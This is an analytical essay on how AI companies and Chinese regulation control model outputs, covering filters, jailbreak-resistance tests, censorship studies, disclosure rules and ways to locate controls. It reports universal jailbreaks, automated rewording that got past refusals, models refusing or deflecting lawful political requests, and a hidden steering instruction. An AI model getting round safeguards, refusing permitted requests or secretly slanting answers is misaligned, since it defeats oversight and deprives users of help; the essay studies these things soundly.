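The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by trying to defeat them, and it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) therefore measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to get past them. It compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Testers got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new approach.

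The report credits additional layers of protection, including better refusal training and filters such as Anthropic's. It doesn't separate their effects, and a comparison of two systems cannot show how much the industry has improved. AISI found that some recent systems could still be defeated with basic, widely available methods. How well a system resisted attack depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to defeat.

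Protection also varies by subject. Davies, who works at AISI, says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, that defeating safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have since strengthened safeguards in other areas. AISI needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards against use for hacking and could not verify OpenAI's final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026).

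Expert hours measure how hard it is to find a weakness. Exploiting one that someone else found may take very little time, at least until the provider fixes it. Automation could also reduce the expert hours needed to find one. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that had produced universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

In theory, a filter weaker than the model it checks cannot catch everything, because the model can interpret some exchanges that the filter cannot. A company could use a filter as capable as the model, but would then pay for roughly twice as much computing.

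### Would these results hold for politics?

Anthropic's filters and AISI's best figures concern a few hazardous subjects, but the technique isn't limited to them. A company could write a constitution that permits questions about Chinese food and geography but forbids questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then generate training examples from it in the same way. Ball and Hackemann warn that making classifiers more precise always makes them better tools for censorship too.

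However, it is harder to keep a political fact secret than to keep someone from making a weapon. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person who gets detailed help with only some of them may still fail. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful tester, which assumes a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. The chance of getting detailed answers about all ten steps of a process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A person who wants to know whether soldiers shot protesters needs only one answer, and a 60% chance of getting it would make the filter nearly useless. Political facts also need a stricter standard, because Anthropic counted an answer as a failure of the filter only if it contained at least half the detail of an answer from an unprotected model, and a single sentence can confirm that soldiers shot protesters.

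Harmless questions are also more common on political subjects. AISI suggests that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to defend without blocking useful requests. Few people need to know how to purify a nerve agent, but students, journalists and tourists ask about governments every day. If wrong refusals rose for ordinary chemistry questions, a filter against criticism of a ruling party would probably wrongly refuse even more ordinary questions about history, law and economics. People would also disagree more about how to label political texts. Officials might not agree on whether a joke about a minister counts as criticism, whereas chemists can usually agree on whether a text explains how to make a poison.

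As with data filtering, a narrow political target, such as one event or one banned organisation, should be easier to filter than a broad one, such as "content that harms national unity".

But a censor may not need the precision that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic worked to reduce wrong refusals because it considers them harmful to its customers. A company that is punished for every forbidden answer, but not for refusing too much, could choose a low threshold for blocking and accept thousands of wrong blocks. Most users are also not experts with seven hours to spend on defeating a filter. A filter that a determined person could defeat in ten minutes might still keep most people from reading about an event, particularly if they don't know there is anything to look for.

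### Why filters stay behind when a model is downloaded

A filter runs alongside the model on the provider's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights, which don't contain the filter. The developer can publish a filter with the model, but the user decides whether to run it. This is true even of a probe, which reads the model's activations but is a separate, very small set of numbers. Davies estimates that open-weight systems are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

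However, filters can be distributed separately from models. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is open-weight, anyone who runs a chatbot can download it and attach it to another company's model. A business could offer an uncensored open-weight model with a filter that enforces its country's rules. Its customers would face restrictions that the model's developer didn't choose and that researchers couldn't detect by examining the model's published weights.

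### Filters on the five measures

Running a filter takes anywhere from almost no computing, for keywords and probes, to as much as 16% of all computing, for OpenAI's policy-reading model. Each message a filter checks uses more computing, so companies put a lot of work into reserving the most demanding filters for suspicious cases. Building a good filter also takes people. Anthropic paid $95,000 to the outsiders who tested its prototype, in addition to its own staff's wages.

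Evidence of efficacy is better for filters than for the other methods, because developers can count what a filter blocks and adjust its threshold. For narrow hazardous subjects, the best filters stop nearly all known kinds of attack and very few ordinary requests. For broad political subjects, filters are likely to miss more of what they are meant to block and to block more ordinary requests. Filters can remove an answer, but they cannot change its slant to favour a government.

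A company can change a keyword list, a written policy or a system prompt within minutes. Changing a trained classifier takes longer, because the developer has to generate examples, train the model and choose new thresholds. OpenAI reports that it can update policies faster with Safety Reasoner than by retraining a classifier. OpenAI often launches a product with strict rules, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks.

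Whether outsiders can notice a block depends on how the company presents it. An answer that disappears halfway through is one of the clearest signs of suppression a user can get, but a company could instead have the filter trigger a polite, newly written refusal that looks like the model's own. Companies usually keep their filters' rules private. Sharma and colleagues published their constitution for chemical weapons but withheld some details of their method for security reasons. A policy-reading filter can write out its reasoning, but OpenAI cautions that this reasoning may include rules that are not in the policy, so it doesn't fully explain the filter's decisions.

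On a hosted model, a well-made filter is harder to circumvent than a system prompt, because the user cannot simply prompt the model to ignore it. Circumvention has taken hours of expert work for the best-defended subjects, but minutes for others on the same system. On a downloaded model it takes no skill, since the user can just leave the filter out.

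## China's rules and the behaviour of Chinese models

The Chinese government requires most of these controls, so Chinese developers have less freedom than others to choose among them. The rules cover training data, post-training and filters, and set targets for how often a model must refuse. Several research teams have tested Chinese models on political questions and found a lot of suppression, but it has been harder to trace that suppression to the rules.

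### From socialist values to numerical targets

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes its main provisions. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it opens to the public.

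An engineer cannot train a model on a phrase like "harms the nation's image" without further guidance. China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) supplied that guidance in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard by China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards agency (SAC), is based on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies that have to follow the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to draft it.

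The two documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable medical information. Chinese companies therefore use much the same procedures to suppress criticism of the state and to protect privacy.

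| Point of control | What the company must do | Targets and intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sample every source before and after collecting from it, then filter all the data | Reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of 4,000 items must pass a check by hand |
| Post-training | Treat safety as a main measure of quality, and have a second person review every safety example | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 test questions must contain none of the 31 risks |
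| Refusals | Refuse questions that are obviously extreme or seek illegal content, and answer all others | Refuse at least 95% of questions on one list and at most 5% on another, with 300 drawn from each |
| Filters | Check users' messages with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend repeat offenders | At least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly |

The test questions need updating at least monthly. The update intervals suit the methods, since a keyword list is much quicker to change than a trained model.

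Companies have considerable discretion over the keywords. They must include at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, or 2,500 in all. They can choose the other 7,500 freely, within these 17 categories or outside them.

Some of these numbers are more binding than others. In 2024 TC260 made the refusal rates mandatory but only recommended the list sizes and update intervals, and a company could miss a recommendation without affecting its overall result. The 2025 standard puts both the list sizes and the refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference", but its main text still requires 90% of answers to be acceptable.

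Both documents define "model-generated content" as what the model itself produces, before any other processing. A company would therefore seem to fail the 90% test if its model writes forbidden answers, even if a filter then deletes them. Companies have to build restrictions into the model as well as around it, and restrictions in the weights remain when someone downloads the model. Neither document's main requirements mention system prompts, but a company could presumably use one to help its model pass, because a prompt changes what the model itself writes.

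### A limit on over-refusal

The rules also discourage companies from making models that refuse every question that touches on politics. The list of questions that a model should answer must have at least 500 entries and cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses more than 15 of the 300 questions sampled from this list fails.

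Because the tests use samples, companies have a reason to aim beyond the targets. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% on forbidden questions has only about a 57% chance of refusing at least 285 in a sample of 300. To have a 98% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 97%. The same calculation applies to the limit on over-refusal, so a cautious company would aim for a rate of about 3% rather than 5%.

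Even a 5% limit allows a much higher refusal rate than the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's latest filter refused, although the figures aren't directly comparable because China's test uses questions on sensitive subjects and most real traffic is about other things. The limit also protects questions about China more clearly than it protects criticism, since a company could comply by answering every question about the history of the Communist Party with the party's own account.

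Passing the test is weak evidence of how a model will answer other questions. The company writes its own test questions, and SAMR and SAC suggest using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model before testing it again. A model trained this way might do well on questions like those it was trained on and fail on others, which gives regulators a reason to test it with their own questions.

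### Testing and enforcement in practice

Press reports from 2024, which Ball and Hackemann cite, suggest that the CAC asks for far more than the written minimum. Companies reportedly have to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, compared with 2,000 in the written rules, and a list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts to refuse, compared with 500 in the rules. About half of the prompts to refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Only three of the 17 risks that the refusal list must cover are plainly political, so regulators seem to give politics more weight in practice than it has in the standard.

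The government also restricts access to training material and supplies its own. In 2023 it blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets. Meanwhile, the party newspaper *People's Daily* was developing a "mainstream values corpus" of text that officials consider safe.

Pan and Xu cite CAC figures showing that 238 services completed registration in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

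Inspections continue after launch. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against what it called the abuse of AI. It reported that Baichuan, a model developer, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that two other companies had made their software better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This is unusually direct evidence that officials pressed companies to change particular controls, although the CAC was describing its own success.

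In 2024 TC260 told companies to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, companies set their own limit and announce it to users. The 2024 document also barred companies from training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules. The new section on data sources leaves out this ban, but the standard's general duty to filter out illegal content probably covers most of the same material.

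New provisions require a company whose model runs on a user's own device to include a security module that checks answers against a keyword list, keeps logs and updates the list whenever the device is online. The module is meant to preserve run-time control after the model leaves the company's computers. It could work on a phone whose maker controls the software, but not on a computer whose owner has downloaded only the weights.

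Outsiders can read most of these requirements but not the material companies use to meet them. A service must disclose its limitations and summarise the models it uses, but it doesn't have to publish its keywords or test questions. China issued a companion standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, in April 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found no public copy of the full final text when it published its translation of a draft. CSET questions how far the government can enforce the stricter parts of the main standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

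### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

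Some answers left out facts or replaced them with false ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. But Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the foreign models, so the Chinese and foreign groups differ much less clearly in inaccuracy than in refusal. The false description of Liu could also be an ordinary mistake by a model whose training data contained little about him.

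Pan and Xu tested two explanations, other than compliance with the rules, for why Chinese models refuse more often than foreign ones. The first was that Chinese models had learned from censored Chinese text, in which case they should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The second was that Chinese companies were less capable or served customers with different tastes, in which case the gap between Chinese and foreign models should be about as large on less sensitive topics. It was much smaller on the 30 such topics tested.

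Neither test rules out an influence from training data. A model can use what it learned from Chinese text when it answers in English, and censored text has its largest gaps on the subjects officials consider sensitive. Still, the pattern fits deliberate restriction better than a general lack of ability.

The version of ChatGLM tested predated the Interim Measures and refused far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards, which suggests that the rules may have increased refusals. Foreign models showed little change over the same period. However, ChatGLM is one model from one company, and it differed from the others in much more than its release date. China also had strict censorship laws before August 2023, so ChatGLM's developer wasn't necessarily free to ignore politics. Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

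### Blocks around the model and gaps in its answers

A comparison of refusal rates can't show where a refusal came from. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined blocking outside the model. In March 2025, the researchers put 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, to the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They ran every question five times on each service and recorded both what the server sent and what appeared on the screen.

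Researchers found blocks on questions, answers and search results. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen blocked the same questions on repeated attempts. Blocks on answers were much less consistent, as one would expect when the model words its answer differently each time. In some cases the server had sent a nearly complete answer before the service withdrew it, which shows that the model itself had not refused to answer.

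This is strong evidence that the companies run their own filters, separate from the model's weights, because neither foreign training data nor a cautious model can explain why a service deletes a finished answer. The study cannot show whether an official asked for a particular block or the company added it as a precaution.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tried to distinguish blocks from omissions in DeepSeek-R1, which displays its reasoning before its answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives censored articles. Using the API rather than the chat app, they asked the model in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China.

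Only 12 topics, or 1.9%, produced no answer at all. Four of these returned an error message about risky content, which almost certainly came from a filter. The other eight returned a blank, whose source is less certain. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the model gave an answer that contained none of the words in the topic, though its reasoning had used at least one. The researchers measured this with a relevance score:

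relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning)

A score of 0 shows that the answer avoided the topic's wording, but not that the model knew the censored facts, because the words came from the question and the model could have used them only to restate it. A short, open refusal could also score 0. This may partly explain why DeepSeek appears to refuse much more often in Pan and Xu's study, which counted such refusals separately. The two teams also asked different questions.

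None of the 20 non-sensitive topics that Qiu and colleagues used for comparison scored 0, but 20 topics is a small sample. If the true rate of zero scores were 11% for every kind of topic, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the 20 scored 0 (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). The comparison topics also had nothing to do with China, so they can't distinguish the effect of sensitivity from a general difficulty with Chinese subjects. However, scores were significantly lower overall for sensitive topics, and the failures were concentrated in law, politics and history, with none in technology or the environment.

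To find out what was missing, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its response as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with V3's responses, R1's answers used words such as "government", "transparency" and "oversight" less often, and used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in *People's Daily*, more often. This part of the study is less convincing because V3 is a Chinese model with restrictions of its own. It may also have treated the reasoning as a text to review, which would explain why it so often used words such as "objective", "dimension" and "suggestion".

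Qiu and colleagues say the restrictions could come from the training data, from post-training or from filtering. Their results make filtering an unlikely explanation for most of the omissions, since a filter normally blocks an answer rather than rewriting it. The results can't distinguish between the effects of training data and post-training.

### Changing one detail of a request

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided many of these difficulties by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying where it took place (China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place), whether it supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise other people. When they changed the country, they altered only the city names and the word for the government.

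In English, the models openly refused these shares of requests:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models (two GPTs, Claude, Gemini) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and referred the user to official channels. A generally cautious model would have refused both requests or neither. The fictional setting also rules out an unfamiliar place name as the reason.

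The Chinese models were also more sensitive to organising than to criticism:

| Direction of the request | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

Asking for help to organise raised the refusal rate by 30.1 percentage points for supporters of the government and 24.0 for opponents, an average of about 27. Opposing the government raised it by an average of only 15 points. In a small set of comparison requests, organising a non-political activity raised it by 8 points, so organising itself seems to account for some of the 27-point increase but not most of it.

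This resembles what political scientists have found on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could mobilise people, even in support of the government. The models were less tolerant of criticism, refusing 42% of requests that only expressed opposition. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three that never declined the task correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical ones as unconnected with organising.

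Liu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for this extra caution. Developers may make their models refuse too much because the penalty for a forbidden answer is greater than for an unnecessary refusal. Training models to avoid other harms may also have made them cautious about politics. Or the caution may come from the training data. Liu and colleagues observed only the finished models, so they cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

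The study also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the filters, because the researchers counted a block by the provider's software as a refusal. The results for the two small open-weight models suggest that some of the effect is in the weights, but one of those models is American and the published average combines the two.

Chinese regulation may not explain the whole China effect, because the American models also refused requests set in China more often than identical ones set elsewhere. The difference was 23 points for the American models and 62 for the Chinese ones. Almost all the American models' refusals concerned organising, possibly because their developers considered organising in China dangerous for the user, or because their training data described it that way.

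A broader comparison in the same study tested whether Chinese models, compared with American ones, refused political requests in particular or just harmful requests in general. The result was inconclusive. The estimated difference was 18.4 points, but about 24% of random ways of dividing the eight models into two groups produced a difference at least as large. Excluding GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated the difference. A single refusal rate for "Chinese models" can therefore depend heavily on which models are included.

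Models that refused strictly could still be circumvented. An automated tool reworded requests from a separate political set that the Chinese models had first refused in English. With up to 64 attempts per request, it got answers to 74.5% of them. Claude and Gemini also refused often, but the tool succeeded much less often against them. Liu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. A Chinese company whose model passes the official test, which uses ordinary questions, may have little reason to spend more on making it resist unusual ones.

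### How the language of the question matters

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points. But the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank by about 42 points, partly because the models deflected more often. In Chinese, 23% of their answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap again but didn't fully restore it.

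An auditor who counts only open refusals would underestimate the suppression that Chinese speakers experience. Studies are also difficult to compare. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but they asked for information, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports a different pattern on Taiwan. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions in Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided phrases associated with Beijing. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but one in English. Kimi passed two in Chinese and one in English, and the largest Qwen model passed none in either language.

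The lower English scores are not enough to support Ko's inference that the developers meant to spread Beijing's position abroad. A gap of four questions out of ten could easily be chance. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which Ahmed and colleagues' work on the two scripts suggests would draw on more text from Taiwan and Hong Kong. That alone could make the Chinese answers more favourable to Taiwan. The study is better evidence that the Chinese models tend to follow Beijing's line on sovereignty, or decline to answer, in both languages, though a Taiwanese politician chose the standard used to judge them.

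### Restrictions passed from one model to another

A developer outside China can unknowingly train some of these restrictions into its own model. Many companies train new models partly on text that other models have written, a practice called distillation when the aim is to copy a stronger model's abilities. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses its answers, including any refusals or official slogans, as examples in supervised fine-tuning.

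Suppose a developer trains a new model on 100,000 answers from a Chinese model, 1,000 of them about Chinese politics (these counts are invented). If the Chinese model refuses or deflects 36% of the political questions, the training data contains 360 examples of avoiding the subject, and few developers would notice them among the rest. Perplexity's R1 1776 took only 40,000 examples to reverse such behaviour across about 300 subjects, so a few hundred might be enough to teach some of it.

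The effect should depend on what the developer asks. A developer that collects only mathematics and code faces less risk than one that copies general conversation, because answers to mathematics problems contain no party slogans. Developers can also search the collected answers for refusals and delete them, but deflections and slanted summaries are harder to find, for the same reasons that auditors miss them.

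Naseh and colleagues, cited by Ko, found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it. Qiu and colleagues found much lower rates of censorship in R1 itself than Naseh's team found in the distilled models. Qiu's team suspects that the distilled versions were stricter, or that DeepSeek filtered its own API more lightly.

These findings support the idea that the restrictions are partly in R1's answers and not only in the software around it. They are less conclusive about whether distilled models inherit the restrictions from R1, because the ones that Qiu and colleagues mention started from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model that could have contributed restrictions of its own. A better test would be to take a model developed outside China, ask it political questions before and after training on R1's answers, and repeat the training with answers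 from a model that doesn't avoid those subjects.

The 2024 requirements apply only to services offered to the public in China, but a developer elsewhere who trains a model on a compliant model's answers may reproduce some of its restrictions. If this proves common, Chinese rules would affect services that never registered with the CAC and have no users in China. As with over-refusal, these inherited restrictions count as censorship only if the developer learns of them and decides to keep them.

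## What outsiders can learn about a model's controls

Chinese companies keep their keyword lists and refusal examples private, so researchers have had to infer the controls from the models' answers. Companies elsewhere publish more, but rarely enough to explain why a model refused to answer a particular question. Outsiders have to combine what a company discloses with their own tests of its product.

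### What companies publish

Some companies publish the guidelines they train their models to follow during post-training. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026, replacing an earlier list of principles. Both explain in ordinary language how a model should behave, so anyone can compare them with its answers. If a model refuses a question that its guidelines allow, either the training has failed in that case or an unpublished rule applies. Outsiders can't tell which from the guidelines alone, and the companies don't publish all their training examples or their instructions to human evaluators.

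Anthropic and xAI also publish system prompts, although xAI's record has had gaps. Companies reveal less about their filters. Usage policies list what customers may not do, but usually leave out the filters' word lists and thresholds. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws. A reader can't tell from that rule whether a company enforces it with training or a filter, or whose law applies when someone in Australia asks about Thailand.

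*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, from the sources of training data to the energy used in training. The average score was about 41 out of 100, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
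| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several criteria stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored poorly. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall. But some of the decline is real. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously disclosed.

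The index is a loose guide to controls on speech, because it also covers subjects such as energy use. xAI tied for the lowest score, 14, although it publishes system prompts that most of its competitors keep private. DeepSeek scored only 32 despite releasing its weights. Researchers can run its models and ask them anything, but don't know what text DeepSeek removed before training.

### Disclosure rules in Europe and the United States

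Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers. All but the one for Microsoft's Phi model met their standard. They found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI.

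In March 2026, the European Commission could not yet enforce the duty. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to leading developers, but these concerned security practices, according to Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

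Even a complete summary would reveal more about the data a developer used than about the data it removed. The Commission's template covers the main data sources, including the most heavily scraped websites, and measures to remove illegal content. A developer that deleted every page about a lawful protest could probably complete the template without mentioning the protest.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required developers to post information about their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists 12 categories they must cover, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how detailed it must be, so a statement such as "We removed unsafe content" might be enough.

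The US government also asks for information as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on how to apply the order and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. For each purchase, agencies must obtain the usage policy, documentation of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as details of post-training and system prompts.

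Under these rules, purchasing officers get information that the public may never see. The rules apply to what the government buys, and a company could sell the government a version with different instructions from those in the public app.

### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would reach the public app as well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that the proposal builds directly on the order against "woke AI". A second executive order, issued on the same day as the budget office's memorandum, told the FTC to explain how the law on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The order allowed 90 days (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), but the FTC took until 1 July 2026.

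The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) explains that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC is concerned that companies may steer answers towards undisclosed ideological objectives instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises neutrality while deliberately directing its chatbot towards liberal views.

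Under the policy, a company could offer a slanted chatbot and avoid a charge of deception by being truthful about the model's aims. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, says the policy focuses on deception about an AI system's objectives. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation looks like a plausible target, since users weren't told about it. OpenAI's hidden instruction on voter registration would be a harder case, because sending people to an official website has no obvious ideological objective.

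The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws where the two conflict. The FTC (2026) singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output.

Opponents object mainly on free-speech grounds. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues that the FTC's power over deception covers commercial speech, such as advertisements, and that the proposal doesn't explain how the First Amendment would let the agency apply that power to a model's answers. EFF objects that the FTC would judge accuracy without defining it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, agrees with the FTC that state laws could violate free speech but questions the authority the agency invokes.

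Even if the FTC's proposed policy is lawful, it would be hard to apply. The media advocacy group Free Press (2026) says the policy distinguishes design decisions that suppress accuracy from technological errors such as hallucinations. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the agency has no test to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Unlike academic testers, the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, but it would still need grounds for suspecting a particular company.

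In *Chilling Political Dissent*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Clay Calvert (2026) doubts that the FTC has found a real problem. He calls the FTC's premise speculative and its idea of consumers' reasonable expectations "amorphous". He quotes a complaint that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with the Oversight Board's measurements of models refusing to criticise repressive governments.

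The contrast is fair as evidence of a pattern. But the FTC's theory depends on why the models refused, which the Board could not establish, so the Board's results alone would not prove that any company had secretly pursued an ideological objective. Still, xAI admitted that the February instruction existed, although it blamed one employee, so hidden steering is not purely hypothetical.

The public comment period closed on 31 July, and Mint still described the policy as a proposal in September. The FTC has given no date for a final version. BCLP notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, so even the final version would not remove the need to prove deception in each case.

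### Finding a control by comparison

Testers without access to a company's documents can narrow down where a refusal comes from. They change one part of the system or the request, keep the rest the same as much as possible, and see whether the answers change.

| Comparison | What a consistent difference suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app against API | The app has an extra system prompt or filter | The app uses another version of the model, web search or stored information about the user |
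| Hosted model against downloaded weights | The provider's software adds a control | The versions differ, or the downloaded copy is compressed or uses other settings |
| Base model against post-trained model | Post-training changed the behaviour | The base model misunderstood the request, since nobody had trained it to follow instructions |
| One language against another | The model treats speakers of the two languages differently | The training text, the amount of post-training or the quality of the translation differs |
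| Requests that differ in one detail | The model or its filter responds to that detail | The detail also changes something else, such as the danger to the user |

Suppose an app refuses a question about a protest 90% of the time, while the same model refuses it 60% of the time through an API without filters (the rates are invented). The app's own controls must then stop some of the answers that the model would otherwise give. If they stop a share s of them,

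0.60 + (1 − 0.60) × s = 0.90

so s is 0.75. The simple gap of 30 percentage points understates these controls, because they can only stop answers that the model hasn't already refused to give.

A tester would need more than a few tries to establish that a model refuses a request more often in its app than through its API. Nine refusals out of ten in the app and six out of ten through the API could be due to chance. If the true rates were equal and there were 15 refusals in all, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time. If the same rates held over a hundred tries on each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

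If the downloaded weights also refuse 60% of the time, the remaining refusals come from training. The tester can then prompt the base model about the protest. If the base model describes it accurately and the post-trained model responds that it has no information, the developer's post-training has probably suppressed the knowledge. If neither model describes the protest, little may have been written about it, or the developer may have filtered the text out. The tester can tell which only from the training data or a reliable record of the filtering.

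A refusal from a base model is also ambiguous, because a model can learn to refuse before post-training begins. Web pages now contain many chatbot conversations, and some developers deliberately add refusals to their pretraining data.

Comparing responses across languages is less useful for locating a control, because a change of language can affect the model at every stage. This is true even of Simplified and Traditional Chinese, which allow identical wording. Matched requests in a single language, such as those of Liu and colleagues, show more clearly what triggers a refusal, but they don't show which control produced it.

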